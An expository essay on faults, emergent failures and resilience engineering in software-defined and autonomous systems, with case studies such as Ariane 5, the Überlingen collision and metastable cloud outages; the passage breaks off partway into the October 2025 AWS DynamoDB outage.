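# Emergent behaviour and resilience engineering in software-defined and autonomous systems

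## Software-defined and autonomous systems, and how they fail

A software-defined system is a physical product or service that gets most of its functions from software, which its maker can change after delivery. An autonomous system chooses its own actions in an open environment for long stretches without a human directing it. A driverless car is both, though neither property implies the other. Cars, aircraft, robots and cloud services (computing that customers rent over the internet) increasingly have one or both properties. Engineers disagree about how to keep these systems safe, partly because they use terms loosely.

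The car industry uses the term "software-defined" the most. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) notes that the term has no single accepted definition, but the definitions it collects agree that software is the main way to create, change and extend what the vehicle does. In the older design, each function had its own small computer, called an electronic control unit, and its program was tied to that hardware. A new feature usually meant another unit, and advanced cars ended up with more than 100. A software-defined car moves these functions onto a few powerful shared computers, and the manufacturer sends new versions over the air. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the older design as wasteful, since several units would each process the same sensor data, but also notes that it kept functions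 separate; moving them onto a shared computer removes some of that separation.

Airliners have had flight-control software for decades, and it changes far more slowly than the software behind a cloud service. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) recounts the crash of a China Airlines A300 at Nagoya in 1994, which killed 264 people. The design of the flight-control software played a part. Earlier incidents had led to a service bulletin that recommended modifying the two flight-control computers but did not require it, and the airline put off the change until the computers next needed repair. Nearly everything a customer gets from a cloud service such as an online database is software running on general-purpose machines, and the operator can replace that software at any hour.

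*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) includes the example of a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land by itself, and a collision could, at worst, start a fire or an explosion. Another example is an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipe or cable through currents that nobody can fully model. An airliner on autopilot is not autonomous, because pilots still direct it. A cloud service that moves work off a broken machine acts without human approval, but it is autonomous only in a limited sense because its operators largely built the environment it runs in. Farrell and colleagues consider how to assure autonomous systems an open question, because sophisticated reasoning in a complex environment makes behaviour hard to predict.

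### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error. Faults include outside disturbances such as a burst of radiation. "Defect" is best kept for flaws in a design, program or part that somebody could in principle find and remove.

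A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Many errors never reach the user, for instance because the program overwrites the bad value before using it. When one component fails, its failure is a fault for any component that depends on it, so the chain from fault to error to failure repeats at each level of a system.

Two further terms, *hazard* and *accident*, come from safety engineering. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A nuclear plant releasing radioactive material is in a hazardous state, but whether people die depends partly on the wind, which the plant's designers do not control. On this definition, brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. An accident is an event in which an unplanned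 and unacceptable loss occurs.

### The loss of Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European space launcher Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened from telemetry, simulation and the memory of two recovered computers.

Those computers belonged to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement. The two systems had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a late hold in the countdown would not require a realignment of 45 minutes or more. This had proved useful once, in 1989.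 Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it to keep the software common to both rockets.

The fault was an instruction in this alignment code that converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767, without protecting against larger values. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload under a target of 80%, and reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin. The variable in the faulty instruction depended on horizontal velocity. The engineers were right about it for Ariane 4, so the fault stayed dormant, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster.

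About 37 seconds into the sequence, the value exceeded the limit and the conversion raised an exception, the processor's signal that it cannot carry out an instruction. The specification required a unit to respond to an exception by reporting the problem, storing the details and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit did so about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The component failure became a fault for the main computer, which processed a diagnostic bit pattern as flight data. The computer ordered the engine nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters away, and the self-destruct system fired as designed. In safety terms, the hazard was a launcher under power with no valid attitude information, and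 the accident was the loss of the vehicle and its mission.

It is hard to say which flaw was the fault. The board traced the loss to "specification and design errors" and observed that the order to stop the processor, not the overflow alone, doomed the mission. The supplier of the inertial units had followed its specification in writing that order. Whether the units failed depends on the definition of failure. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what a system is for, so a service that matches its written specification can still fail if the specification contains a fault. Leveson counts a component as failed only when it breaks its own stated requirements. By her definition, one can argue that the inertial units did not fail, although the launcher clearly did.

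### Why software does not wear out

Software does not crack after years of use, as a fan blade can. The Ariane board wrote that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system", because it is an expression of a detailed design. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*, a software engineer's essay, goes further and argues that a design can contain errors but cannot break. Any error in a program, on this view, was there from the moment it was deployed and only needed the right input to expose it.

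This undermines the usual remedy for worn parts, carrying a spare. The essay gives the example of a database that fails, on average, once in five years, an annual rate of 20%. Adding a standby copy in another data centre would cut the rate to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% a year, only if the two copies failed independently. But a stream of bad commands that fills the first copy's disk may well fill the second's, and corrupted data passes straight from one to the other. Ariane 5's second inertial unit gave no protection for the same reason. The board attributed this to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures.

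A running program can, however, degrade by gradually using up memory or accumulating rounding errors, which Avižienis and colleagues call software ageing. Restarting clears the symptoms, but the cause is still a design fault. They also observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that are hard to reproduce. These faults look random to an operator, and returning to an earlier state and trying again often works. The Ariane fault was "solid", meaning that it returns whenever the same conditions do, and the investigators reproduced it by feeding the flight's trajectory into a simulation. Retrying or running a second copy of the same program is useless against a solid fault, and only a separately designed version offers some protection.

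A software design fault is present from the start of the version that contains it, so an update can bring new faults to a product already in use. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes came from a new design fault rather than ageing, and the fault reached the machines nearly all at once. This risk comes with being able to change a product after sale.

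### Safety and reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. *Engineering a Safer World* begins its criticism of traditional practice with the common confusion between the two. A chemical plant that makes its product year after year without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit loses power can be safe but unreliable, because a poor circuit will stop trains unnecessarily but will not cause a collision.

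The two properties can also conflict. Retreating to a safe state protects people but sacrifices the mission, which the system could continue only at greater risk. Not every system has a safe state as convenient as a red signal. An aircraft cannot pull over like a car and has to keep flying until it can land. Avižienis and colleagues therefore treat safety and reliability as separate attributes of *dependability*, the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust.

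They list four means of achieving it:

- *Fault prevention* keeps faults out in the first place, for example through programming languages that rule out certain mistakes.
- *Fault removal* finds and corrects them, by testing, inspection or mathematical proof, and continues as maintenance once the system is in use.
- *Fault tolerance* avoids failure although faults are present, by detecting errors and recovering from them.
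- *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults remain, how often they will become active and what they will do.

The Ariane programme arguably used all four, but each had a gap. The alignment code was left running even though Ariane 5 had no use for it. The project partners agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the inertial system's requirements, and in 1992 the programme decided to use simulated inertial units in the full-system tests. The standby unit tolerated only hardware faults. The estimate of which variables could overflow was correct for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

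### Before release or during operation

Engineers can work on finding faults before a system enters service, or on coping with the faults and surprises that appear afterwards. It is an open question how far the first approach can make software-defined and autonomous systems safe, and how much they need the second.

One argument for relying on work before release is that if every software fault is in the design from the outset, somebody could in principle find it there. The Ariane board concluded that a ground test using simulated acceleration signals and the predicted flight path would have exposed the failure. Another argument is that protective mechanisms are mostly software too and bring faults of their own; for example, the rule that shut down two healthy inertial units was a protective mechanism.

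The opposite view is that safety must also be produced during operation, because nobody can foresee everything in an open environment. Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola (2024), in *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, a report on a research seminar, argue that designers of autonomous systems work from incomplete models of surroundings that may change. This limits what they can establish at design time, and the systems have to be trustworthy despite remaining design flaws. Much of the responsibility for safety then shifts to the period of use. Ariane also supports this view. The board thought the inertial units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude, in which case the undiscovered overflow might not have destroyed it.

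Few engineers hold either position in pure form. Leveson does not, though she can appear to champion the first. *Safe by design* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, contrasts her with the resilience engineering community, who study how systems cope with events their plans do not cover. It summarises her view as holding that the design must contain the controls that make a system safe, so accidents trace back to design error. But the *STPA Handbook* counts maintenance, operating procedures and government regulation among those controls, and in a column for *Communications of the ACM* Leveson denies that testing or standard formal proof can show software to be safe. Erik Hollnagel, a leading figure in resilience engineering, uses the name "Safety-I" for what he takes engineers to do now. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replies that his description bears little or no resemblance to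 the past 70 years of safety engineering. Burton and colleagues still want specialised work on requirements, design and testing.

Avižienis and colleagues had already argued for combining the four activities, because people carry out all of them and people make mistakes. Prevention lets some faults through, removal misses some of those and occasionally adds new ones, and tolerance depends on mechanisms that themselves need checking. The Ariane board also recommended a mixture of measures. It wanted trajectory data in the specifications, complete simulations before every mission, and sensors that never stopped sending their best available data.

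## What emergent behaviour is, and whether it differs from a defect

Investigators traced the loss of Ariane 5 to a specific instruction. Other failures cannot be traced this way, because every part does what its specification requires and the whole system still does something harmful. Engineers often call these failures emergent, and some conclude that checking the parts, however thoroughly, will not prevent them. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what "emergent" means.

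### Resultant, weak and strong

G. H. Lewes coined the term *emergent* in 1875. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, he called an effect *resultant* if one can calculate it by adding or subtracting its causes, as one adds up the weights of an object's parts. An *emergent* effect is qualitatively new and cannot be calculated this way. His example was the mind, which arises from nerve processes that have no thoughts of their own.

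Later writers ask whether the property can be explained from the parts, by addition or otherwise. The philosopher Mark Bedau gives the example of a circle, which is a shape that a collection of points can have but a single point cannot. Anyone who knows that the points are all equidistant from a centre can deduce the circle, so it is resultant. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau uses "nominally emergent" for any property that a whole can have and its parts cannot. Nearly everything a car does is emergent in this loose sense, since no single component can drive. Safety is too, as Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016) point out for air transport in *Emergent Behaviour*, and as Leveson holds for engineered systems in general.

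A narrower notion is more useful to engineers. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a state of a system *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Simulation means applying the rules to every part, step by step, and seeing whether the state appears. If the state can be derived by a shortcut, such as a formula that directly gives the state at any future time, it is not weakly emergent.

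Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At every tick, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A square block of four living cells never changes, which is easy to deduce from the rules. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, throws out debris for 1,103 ticks and then settles down inside an area of 51 by 109 cells. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find this out was to run the game.

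*Strong* emergence is the bolder claim that the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts, so even a perfect simulation of the parts would miss them. Consciousness is the usual candidate. Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no role for it in current science. Blom and colleagues nevertheless classify an airline's safety culture as strongly emergent, because simulation has not revealed the causal relationships behind it. This is thin evidence, since a better simulation might reveal them. The strong notion has little use for software, because a program's instructions and inputs determine what it does.

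### The phantom traffic jam

Motorway traffic sometimes stops with no accident or roadworks ahead. One driver slows a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and a wave of stopped cars travels backwards along the road. The jam looks emergent, because it is not a property of any single car and a model in which each driver keeps to a preferred speed will not produce it.

The computer scientist John Rushby uses this case to question the concept of emergence in his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*. He adds a rule to the model that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake. The model then produces jams, and more refined versions predict phantom jams as a standing wave. Rushby concludes that a property is emergent only until somebody learns to explain it, and then becomes resultant. For example, the philosopher C. D. Broad thought in 1925 that the behaviour of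 all chemical compounds was emergent, but within a few years quantum mechanics had explained the chemical bond.

Bedau disagrees, because his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovers a short cut for deriving a property, he argues, people learn that it was never weakly emergent. Where no short cut exists, even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through every step. Critics reply that a definition based on what one can derive is still about knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports this objection and tries to answer it.

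Engineers can leave the dispute open, because in practice they can rarely tell whether a shortcut to simulation doesn't exist or just hasn't been found. On either view, they can find a weakly emergent failure before release, since by definition a simulation will reveal it. This is difficult because they have to simulate the right system, with accurate rules for its parts, under the conditions that trigger the failure.

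### Rushby's account of emergent misbehaviour

Rushby uses "emergent misbehaviour" to mean failures of a complex system that nobody predicted from its components, their interactions or its design. He asks how such a failure can happen when engineers have verified both that every component is correct and that the assembled design has the properties they wanted.

One way is an *unanticipated requirement*, a further property S that people turn out to care about but nobody checked. Trying to verify S would have revealed the problem. S is easy to miss when its terms have no meaning at the level of the components. "Collision", for example, describes a car and its surroundings and can't be defined for a brake unit alone.

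The other way is an *unanticipated interaction*, which Rushby writes in logical notation. A‖B ⊢ P means that components A and B, running together, provably satisfy property P. Engineers prove this and A‖C ⊢ Q, then build the system with all three components and find that A‖B‖C ⊬ P, meaning that P no longer follows when C is present. Something C does, perhaps when it fails, disturbs the exchange between A and B, although both still behave correctly.

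In a hypothetical car, a camera unit recognises obstacles, a brake controller operates the brakes, and a recorder stores images for accident investigators. Braking must start within a fifth of a second after an obstacle comes into view, and the recorder must end up with every image. Tests of the camera unit with the brakes confirm the first requirement. Tests of the camera unit with the recorder confirm the second, because the camera unit resends any image that the recorder reports missing. One hot afternoon, the recorder's memory slows down, and it requests several hundred images again. A warning about a pedestrian waits behind these images in the camera unit's queue for half a second, so braking starts too late. All three units have followed their specifications, but the conclusion that braking would start in time depended on an unwritten assumption that the camera unit would have nothing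 else to do.

The same car can illustrate a missing requirement. Suppose it brakes hard for a plastic bag, as P requires, and a van hits it from behind. Nobody had considered whether the driver behind would have time to stop, so no requirement covered it.

According to Rushby, such interactions are why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines. In autonomous machines, they often arise through shared resources. *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) describes a delivery robot whose navigation software could drain the battery needed for the delivery, or use so much processor time that other functions miss their deadlines.

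Rushby attributes all the causes to ignorance of what people will require of the finished system, of everything each component can do, or of how the components interact. Some of his remedies, such as hazard analysis, reduce this ignorance. Another, which he takes from Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini, is to rate how poorly engineers understand each component, work out what this implies for the whole system, and replace the worst ones with simpler parts.

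Engineers can also limit the damage by removing functions the system does not need, or by partitioning memory, processor time and network capacity so that one component cannot use up what another needs. Reserving capacity for warnings would have saved the hypothetical car. Partitioning does not stop components from affecting each other physically, though, and Rushby cites Concorde, where a burst tyre led to a ruptured fuel tank. He also proposes monitoring components during operation and building systems that adapt, but admits that more intelligent components can keep the system from meeting its goals, as the pilots' actions did on Air France flight 447.

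### Is it a different kind of failure?

The argument that emergent failures differ in kind from defects goes roughly as follows.

1. A defect is a flaw in a design, program or part that somebody could find and remove.
2. In some failures, every part meets its specification.
3. The flaw is therefore in no part and exists only in the combination.
4. The harmful property either makes sense only for the whole system or follows from the parts only when they run together.
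5. No inspection of the parts could therefore have found it.
6. Such failures are therefore not defects, and removing defects cannot prevent them.

The second premise is true, as the car shows, but the conclusion is wrong because defects can also exist outside the parts. Avižienis and colleagues count a flaw in a specification as a fault, and the first premise covers designs too. The hypothetical car has such a flaw, because its design does not give warnings priority over images. An engineer could find it and correct it with a line or two of code. Inspecting the parts would not have revealed it, but engineers can also test whole systems. The argument does show that a company will miss these failures if it only checks each supplier's unit against its specification, however carefully it does so.

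Steve Gomez, a student reviewer on a Brown University course, made a similar objection in *11/3 Reviews* (2009). He argued that ants and drivers act without a view of the whole system, but software usually has an architect who does have one, so an architect who fails to predict a behaviour has simply built a buggy system. This argument is persuasive for a single car from one manufacturer, but less so for a service assembled from the products of a dozen companies, which may have no such architect.

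Rushby himself suspects that "emergence" here is "more glitter than substance". He thinks these failures are probably just unexpected, though it may help to treat them as a separate kind in complicated systems. If he is right, any class of failure could be found before release, and calling an accident emergent does not excuse having missed it. Hazard analysis and simulation of the complete system then deserve more money. But they will not find every failure, because some systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself, and every proof and analysis uses a simplified one. Even designers who share Rushby's doubt therefore need some way of coping with what they have missed.

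### Networks and telephones

Jeffrey Mogul brought the idea of emergent behaviour to computer systems research in 2006 with *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*. Complex systems often behave in ways that are hard to predict from their components, and Mogul expected more unwanted behaviour of this sort as software grew more interconnected. He called for a catalogue of its types and causes, and for ways to detect, predict and reduce it.

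One of his examples is the capture effect in early Ethernet networks, where many computers shared one cable. When two of them transmit at once, each waits a random time, chosen from a range that doubles after each failed attempt. The computer that gets through returns to the short range for its next message, while the other keeps its longer range and will probably lose again. Both follow the rule exactly, yet one can keep using the cable while the other sends almost nothing. The missing requirement is fairness, which has no meaning for a single computer.

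Another example comes from the routers that direct traffic between the networks making up the internet. To stop an unstable route from causing endless updates, a router adds a penalty each time the route changes, lets the penalty decay, and ignores the route while the penalty is too high. When a route disappears, routers also try alternatives before they settle, and each attempt produces another change. A single interruption can therefore look like persistent instability, causing routers to suppress a sound route and making the network take much longer to recover. Both mechanisms are sensible, but together they produce almost exactly the kind of unanticipated interaction Rushby describes. Cloud outages prolonged by repeated requests are similar.

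Such problems still occur. *BGP Vortex*, a 2025 conference presentation, starts from a 2001 theorem that routing between networks stabilises if each network prefers routes from its customers over routes from its peers or providers. Another routing feature can break this condition by letting one network lower the preference that another gives to a route. The proof is correct, but it does not cover networks that use the feature this way.

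Rushby notes that most of Mogul's cases involve poor performance or unfairness, and few are outright failures. The cases are also anecdotes, so they cannot show what share of all failures is emergent. James Tavares, another of the Brown students, read them and mostly thought that somebody should fix the bug. Mogul had already warned against this reaction, arguing that explaining a behaviour afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted it. Both views can be right, because engineers can fix an interaction once they know about it, even if they had no practical way of seeing it earlier.

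Telephone companies met the problem when they began to sell optional features. Suppose a subscriber has call waiting, which signals a second caller during a conversation, and also has calls forwarded to a colleague when the line is busy. Each feature has a clear rule for handling a second call, but the rules conflict. This conflict is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because anyone who reads the two specifications together will find it without a simulation. But checking every combination takes a great deal of reading, since a hundred features make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

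### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects a nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

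The aircraft were approaching each other at right angles, at about 36,000 feet. The controller, who was working alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew began to do so within seven seconds, according to the aviation journalist Learmount's account of the flight recorders. TCAS then told them to climb. They kept descending, and the controller's repeated order may have reinforced that decision. Meanwhile the 757's crew had obeyed their own TCAS instruction to descend.

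Two obedient crews stay separated if they are guided by either TCAS or a controller, but the combination of all three produced a collision. TCAS depended on crews following its instructions, and FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that its philosophy allows "only one procedure" after an instruction. The rules did not ensure that crews would follow it. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account, notes that under US regulations pilots were to follow TCAS over the controller, while the international regulations did not address the conflict.

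Überlingen is an imperfect example of emergent failure, however, because not every part worked as it should have. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the first immediate cause investigators listed was air traffic control's failure to notice the danger in time. The conflict between controller and TCAS was also a known flaw in the procedures by July 2002, though it had not been fixed everywhere. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had nearly collided in what Albright calls nearly identical circumstances.

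International rules have since required pilots to follow TCAS, but crews do not always do so. In June 2011 a Germanwings Airbus and a business jet came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other over Switzerland. One crew had followed TCAS at first, then returned to the controller's instructions, according to the official findings that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum.

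Blom and colleagues class Überlingen as weak emergence, although one can work out the fatal sequence by hand. Their better example is a proposed warning system for runways that taxiing aircraft often cross. Early assessments using fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes, indicated that the warning would greatly reduce risk. Simulating the pilots, controllers and equipment over many randomised runs showed only a small reduction. In most cases where the controller could pass on a warning, a pilot had already seen the other aircraft and begun to react. Where no pilot had, the warning often came too late to help. The result depended on the timing of many actions, which a static diagram leaves out, and the analysts found it while the system was still a proposal.

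### Normal accidents

Rushby calls his diagnosis very similar to that of the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) took the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 as its leading case. A valve that should have been open was closed after maintenance. A relief valve then received a command to close but stayed open. Hugues and Cancila explain that the control panel showed the command rather than the relief valve's actual position, so the operators made reasonable choices from false information.

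Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents unavoidable in the long run. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means events follow one another quickly, with little slack and no chance to pause or make substitutions. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department seldom spreads before someone sorts it out. A nuclear plant has both properties. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds new connections. Moving a car's functions onto a few shared computers can increase interactive complexity in the same way.

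The main objection is that the theory is hard to test. Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement and gave no scale for measuring either property. After an accident it is easy to find complexity that nobody had noticed, and if a supposedly dangerous system runs safely for 30 years, a defender can answer that its accident has yet to come. The claim that accidents are "unavoidable in the long run" gives no rate to check against the record. The theory is more useful for comparing designs. Engineers can ask which of two designs for the same system has fewer hidden connections and allows more time to recover, and Rushby accordingly aims to reduce both of Perrow's properties.

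### The York framework

Perrow's two properties give little guidance on who should do what. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) try to fill this gap in *Safer Complex Systems*, a University of York study for the engineering charity programme Engineering X. They trace how complexity arises from causes such as rapid technological change, and how its consequences lead to what they call systemic failures. A systemic failure originates in interactions among the parts or with the environment, though a faulty component may trigger it. If a badly made brake seizes and a tyre bursts on landing, the failure is not systemic. They class the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as systemic because the unsafe behaviour came from the system as a whole, including its pilots, and they think a simulation with pilots responding to failures might have revealed it.

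Analysts using the framework look for each link of the chain at three levels: governance, management, and the technical system with the people who operate it. On the 737 MAX, the pilots' extreme difficulty in overriding the automatic flight-control function was a technical failure. The regulator's decision to let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash was arguably a failure of governance. Including all three levels widens the search for causes well beyond the software, but it does not settle whether the MAX had a defect. One can fairly say it did, since the automatic function acted on data from a single sensor.

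McDermid and colleagues divide the countermeasures by when they act. Design-time controls, such as hazard analysis, simulation and independent assessment, reduce complexity or make its consequences less likely. Operation-time controls, such as monitoring, contingency planning and rehearsal, either stop those consequences from growing into a systemic failure or limit the harm. The team based this first version of the framework on case studies and workshops. It shows only the broadest links between its elements, so it is more useful for describing accidents than for predicting them.

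The team gives operation-time controls more weight in complex systems than in traditional ones, and considers them the only option for systems that nobody designed as a whole. An example would be several companies' driverless fleets sharing one city's streets. Each company can test its own cars before release, but it may not have its competitors' software to test them against.

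## Outages that sustain themselves: a worked case of emergent failure

Cloud services offer some of the clearest examples of emergent failure in software. A surge of traffic or a brief fault overloads a service, which then stays overloaded for hours after traffic returns to normal or engineers repair the fault. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) called this a *metastable failure*, a degraded state that a feedback loop sustains after its trigger has gone. Engineers already had names for particular cases, such as "retry storm" and "death spiral", but nobody had put them in one framework. Brooker (2021), a cloud engineer, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

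### Stable, vulnerable and failed

Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator puts a cache in front of it, which is a fast store that keeps copies of recent answers. If the cache answers nine in ten requests, the service can handle 3,000 requests a second, because only 300 of them reach the database.

Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states. In the *stable* state, load is low enough for the service to recover from a temporary overload by itself. In this example, that means below about 300 requests a second, which the database could handle alone. In the *vulnerable* state, load is higher and everything still works, but a temporary overload can push the service into the *metastable failure* state. There it remains overloaded and does almost no useful work.

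This service is vulnerable at 2,500 requests a second. If the cache restarts and comes back empty, all of those requests go to the database, which falls far behind. The web server drops any request that has waited too long, so it does not copy the database's late answers into the cache. The cache therefore stays empty, which keeps the database overloaded. The restart triggers the outage, but this loop sustains it after the cache is running again.

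Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, use the same database and cache to explain why operators run vulnerable systems all the time. To stay stable, operators would have to turn away nine-tenths of the possible traffic or buy ten times the database capacity. In the talk *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (2024), Charapko, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, argues that some systems cannot avoid the vulnerable state and others can do so only at a high cost.

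### A retry storm in numbers

The most common feedback loop comes from retries. When a program gets no answer in time, it usually resends the request, which is sensible if the message was lost. Suppose a server can process 1,000 requests a second, in order of arrival. Its clients wait two seconds for an answer before resending, up to three times. Normally, 600 new requests arrive each second, and the server answers them almost immediately.

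A surge then brings 2,000 new requests a second for five seconds. The queue grows by 1,000 a second, so after two seconds it holds two seconds' work, and every request that arrives from then on will time out before its turn. The client resends each timed-out request, but the original stays in the queue, so the server later does the full work of producing an answer that nobody is waiting for. A request that times out on every attempt takes four units of the server's work instead of one.

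When the surge ends, new traffic drops back to 600 requests a second, but total demand settles at 4 × 600 = 2,400 a second. The queue keeps growing by 1,400 a second and nobody gets an answer in time. If the surge had lasted only one second, the queue would have reached 1,000 requests, no client would have timed out, and the server would have cleared the backlog in 2.5 seconds.

| New requests per second | Demand when healthy | Demand once everything times out | Change in backlog per second |
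|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 800 | −200 |
| 250 | 250 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 300 | 300 | 1,200 | +200 |
| 600 | 600 | 2,400 | +1,400 |
| 900 | 900 | 3,600 | +2,600 |

At any load between 250 and 1,000 new requests a second, the system therefore works normally but cannot recover unaided once every request times out. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. A system is safe from metastable failure if its normal load is below C / (w_L × w_C), where C is its normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. Here the limit is 1,000 / (4 × 1) = 250 requests a second. If clients could retry without limit, no load would be safe. Retries also multiply across layers. If the clients call an intermediate service that makes four attempts of its own for each of their four, one request can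 become 16, and the safe load falls to about 62 a second.

The standard remedy is *load shedding*, which means refusing some requests so that the server can handle the rest. Suppose the backlog has reached 60,000 requests and the operator admits only 200 new ones a second. Even if every request times out, total demand is 800 requests a second, so the backlog shrinks by 200 a second and clears in about five minutes. Once the wait falls below two seconds, first attempts succeed, the retries stop, and the operator can readmit the other 400 requests a second. Even if the operator halved the normal traffic to 300 new requests a second, the backlog would still grow.

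This highly simplified calculation assumes that every request takes the same amount of work, that refusing one takes none, that the queue has no limit, that clients always use all their retries, and that every attempt times out. The last assumption describes the worst case, which a system takes time to reach. Huang and colleagues also prove that a system recovers if, when the trigger ends, the loop has amplified the overload by less than the ratio of capacity to normal load. That ratio is 1.67 at a normal load of 600 requests a second but only 1.11 at 900, so engineers at a busier service have less time to remove the trigger.

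If the queue is limited, the operator may not have to shed nearly as much load. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles 10 requests a second, with a normal load of 9.5, a timeout of nine seconds and three retries. Ten minutes after a 200-second surge, the queue was still full. The worst-case rule would require cutting the load to 2.5 requests a second, but in the simulation a cut to 8 brought a quick recovery. This is probably because the queue held only about 100 requests, or ten seconds' work, so many requests still finished in time. The paper also proves that in its model a full queue eventually drains by chance, so "cannot recover" means that recovery may take far too long to be useful.

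### How common such failures are

The 2021 paper drew its examples from Facebook and gave no figures for how often such failures happen. Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports from large cloud providers and smaller companies (over 600, according to the conference slides, Huang 2022). They looked for a temporary trigger, a loop that outlasted it, and typical remedies such as load shedding. They found 21 metastable failures and added one from Twitter, where some of them worked, which gives the 22 reported in the paper's abstract.

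The outages lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days, most commonly four to ten hours. Engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration change or an undetected bug, were among the triggers in about 45% of cases, and load spikes in about 35%. Many cases had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers used load shedding in more than half of the recoveries. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. (AWS, Amazon Web Services, is Amazon's cloud business.)

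These numbers don't show what share of all outages is metastable, because companies mostly publish reports on serious failures. Many reports also lacked detail, so Huang and colleagues used their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. One of the 21 cases, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity, recovered by itself once the trigger was gone, so it does not meet their definition and better illustrates the stable state.

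In the Twitter case, the loop reduced capacity instead of adding load. During a peak-load test on a busy day, a growing queue used more memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of memory it no longer needs. This slowed its other work and lengthened the queue further. Engineers shed load three times before the success rate stopped falling, but it stayed below target until they restarted the service.

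### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage that began with an ordinary software defect. The outage started in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October and lasted fourteen and a half hours.

The defect was in the software that maintains the internet address records of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so the system can survive the loss of one copy. An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it starts.

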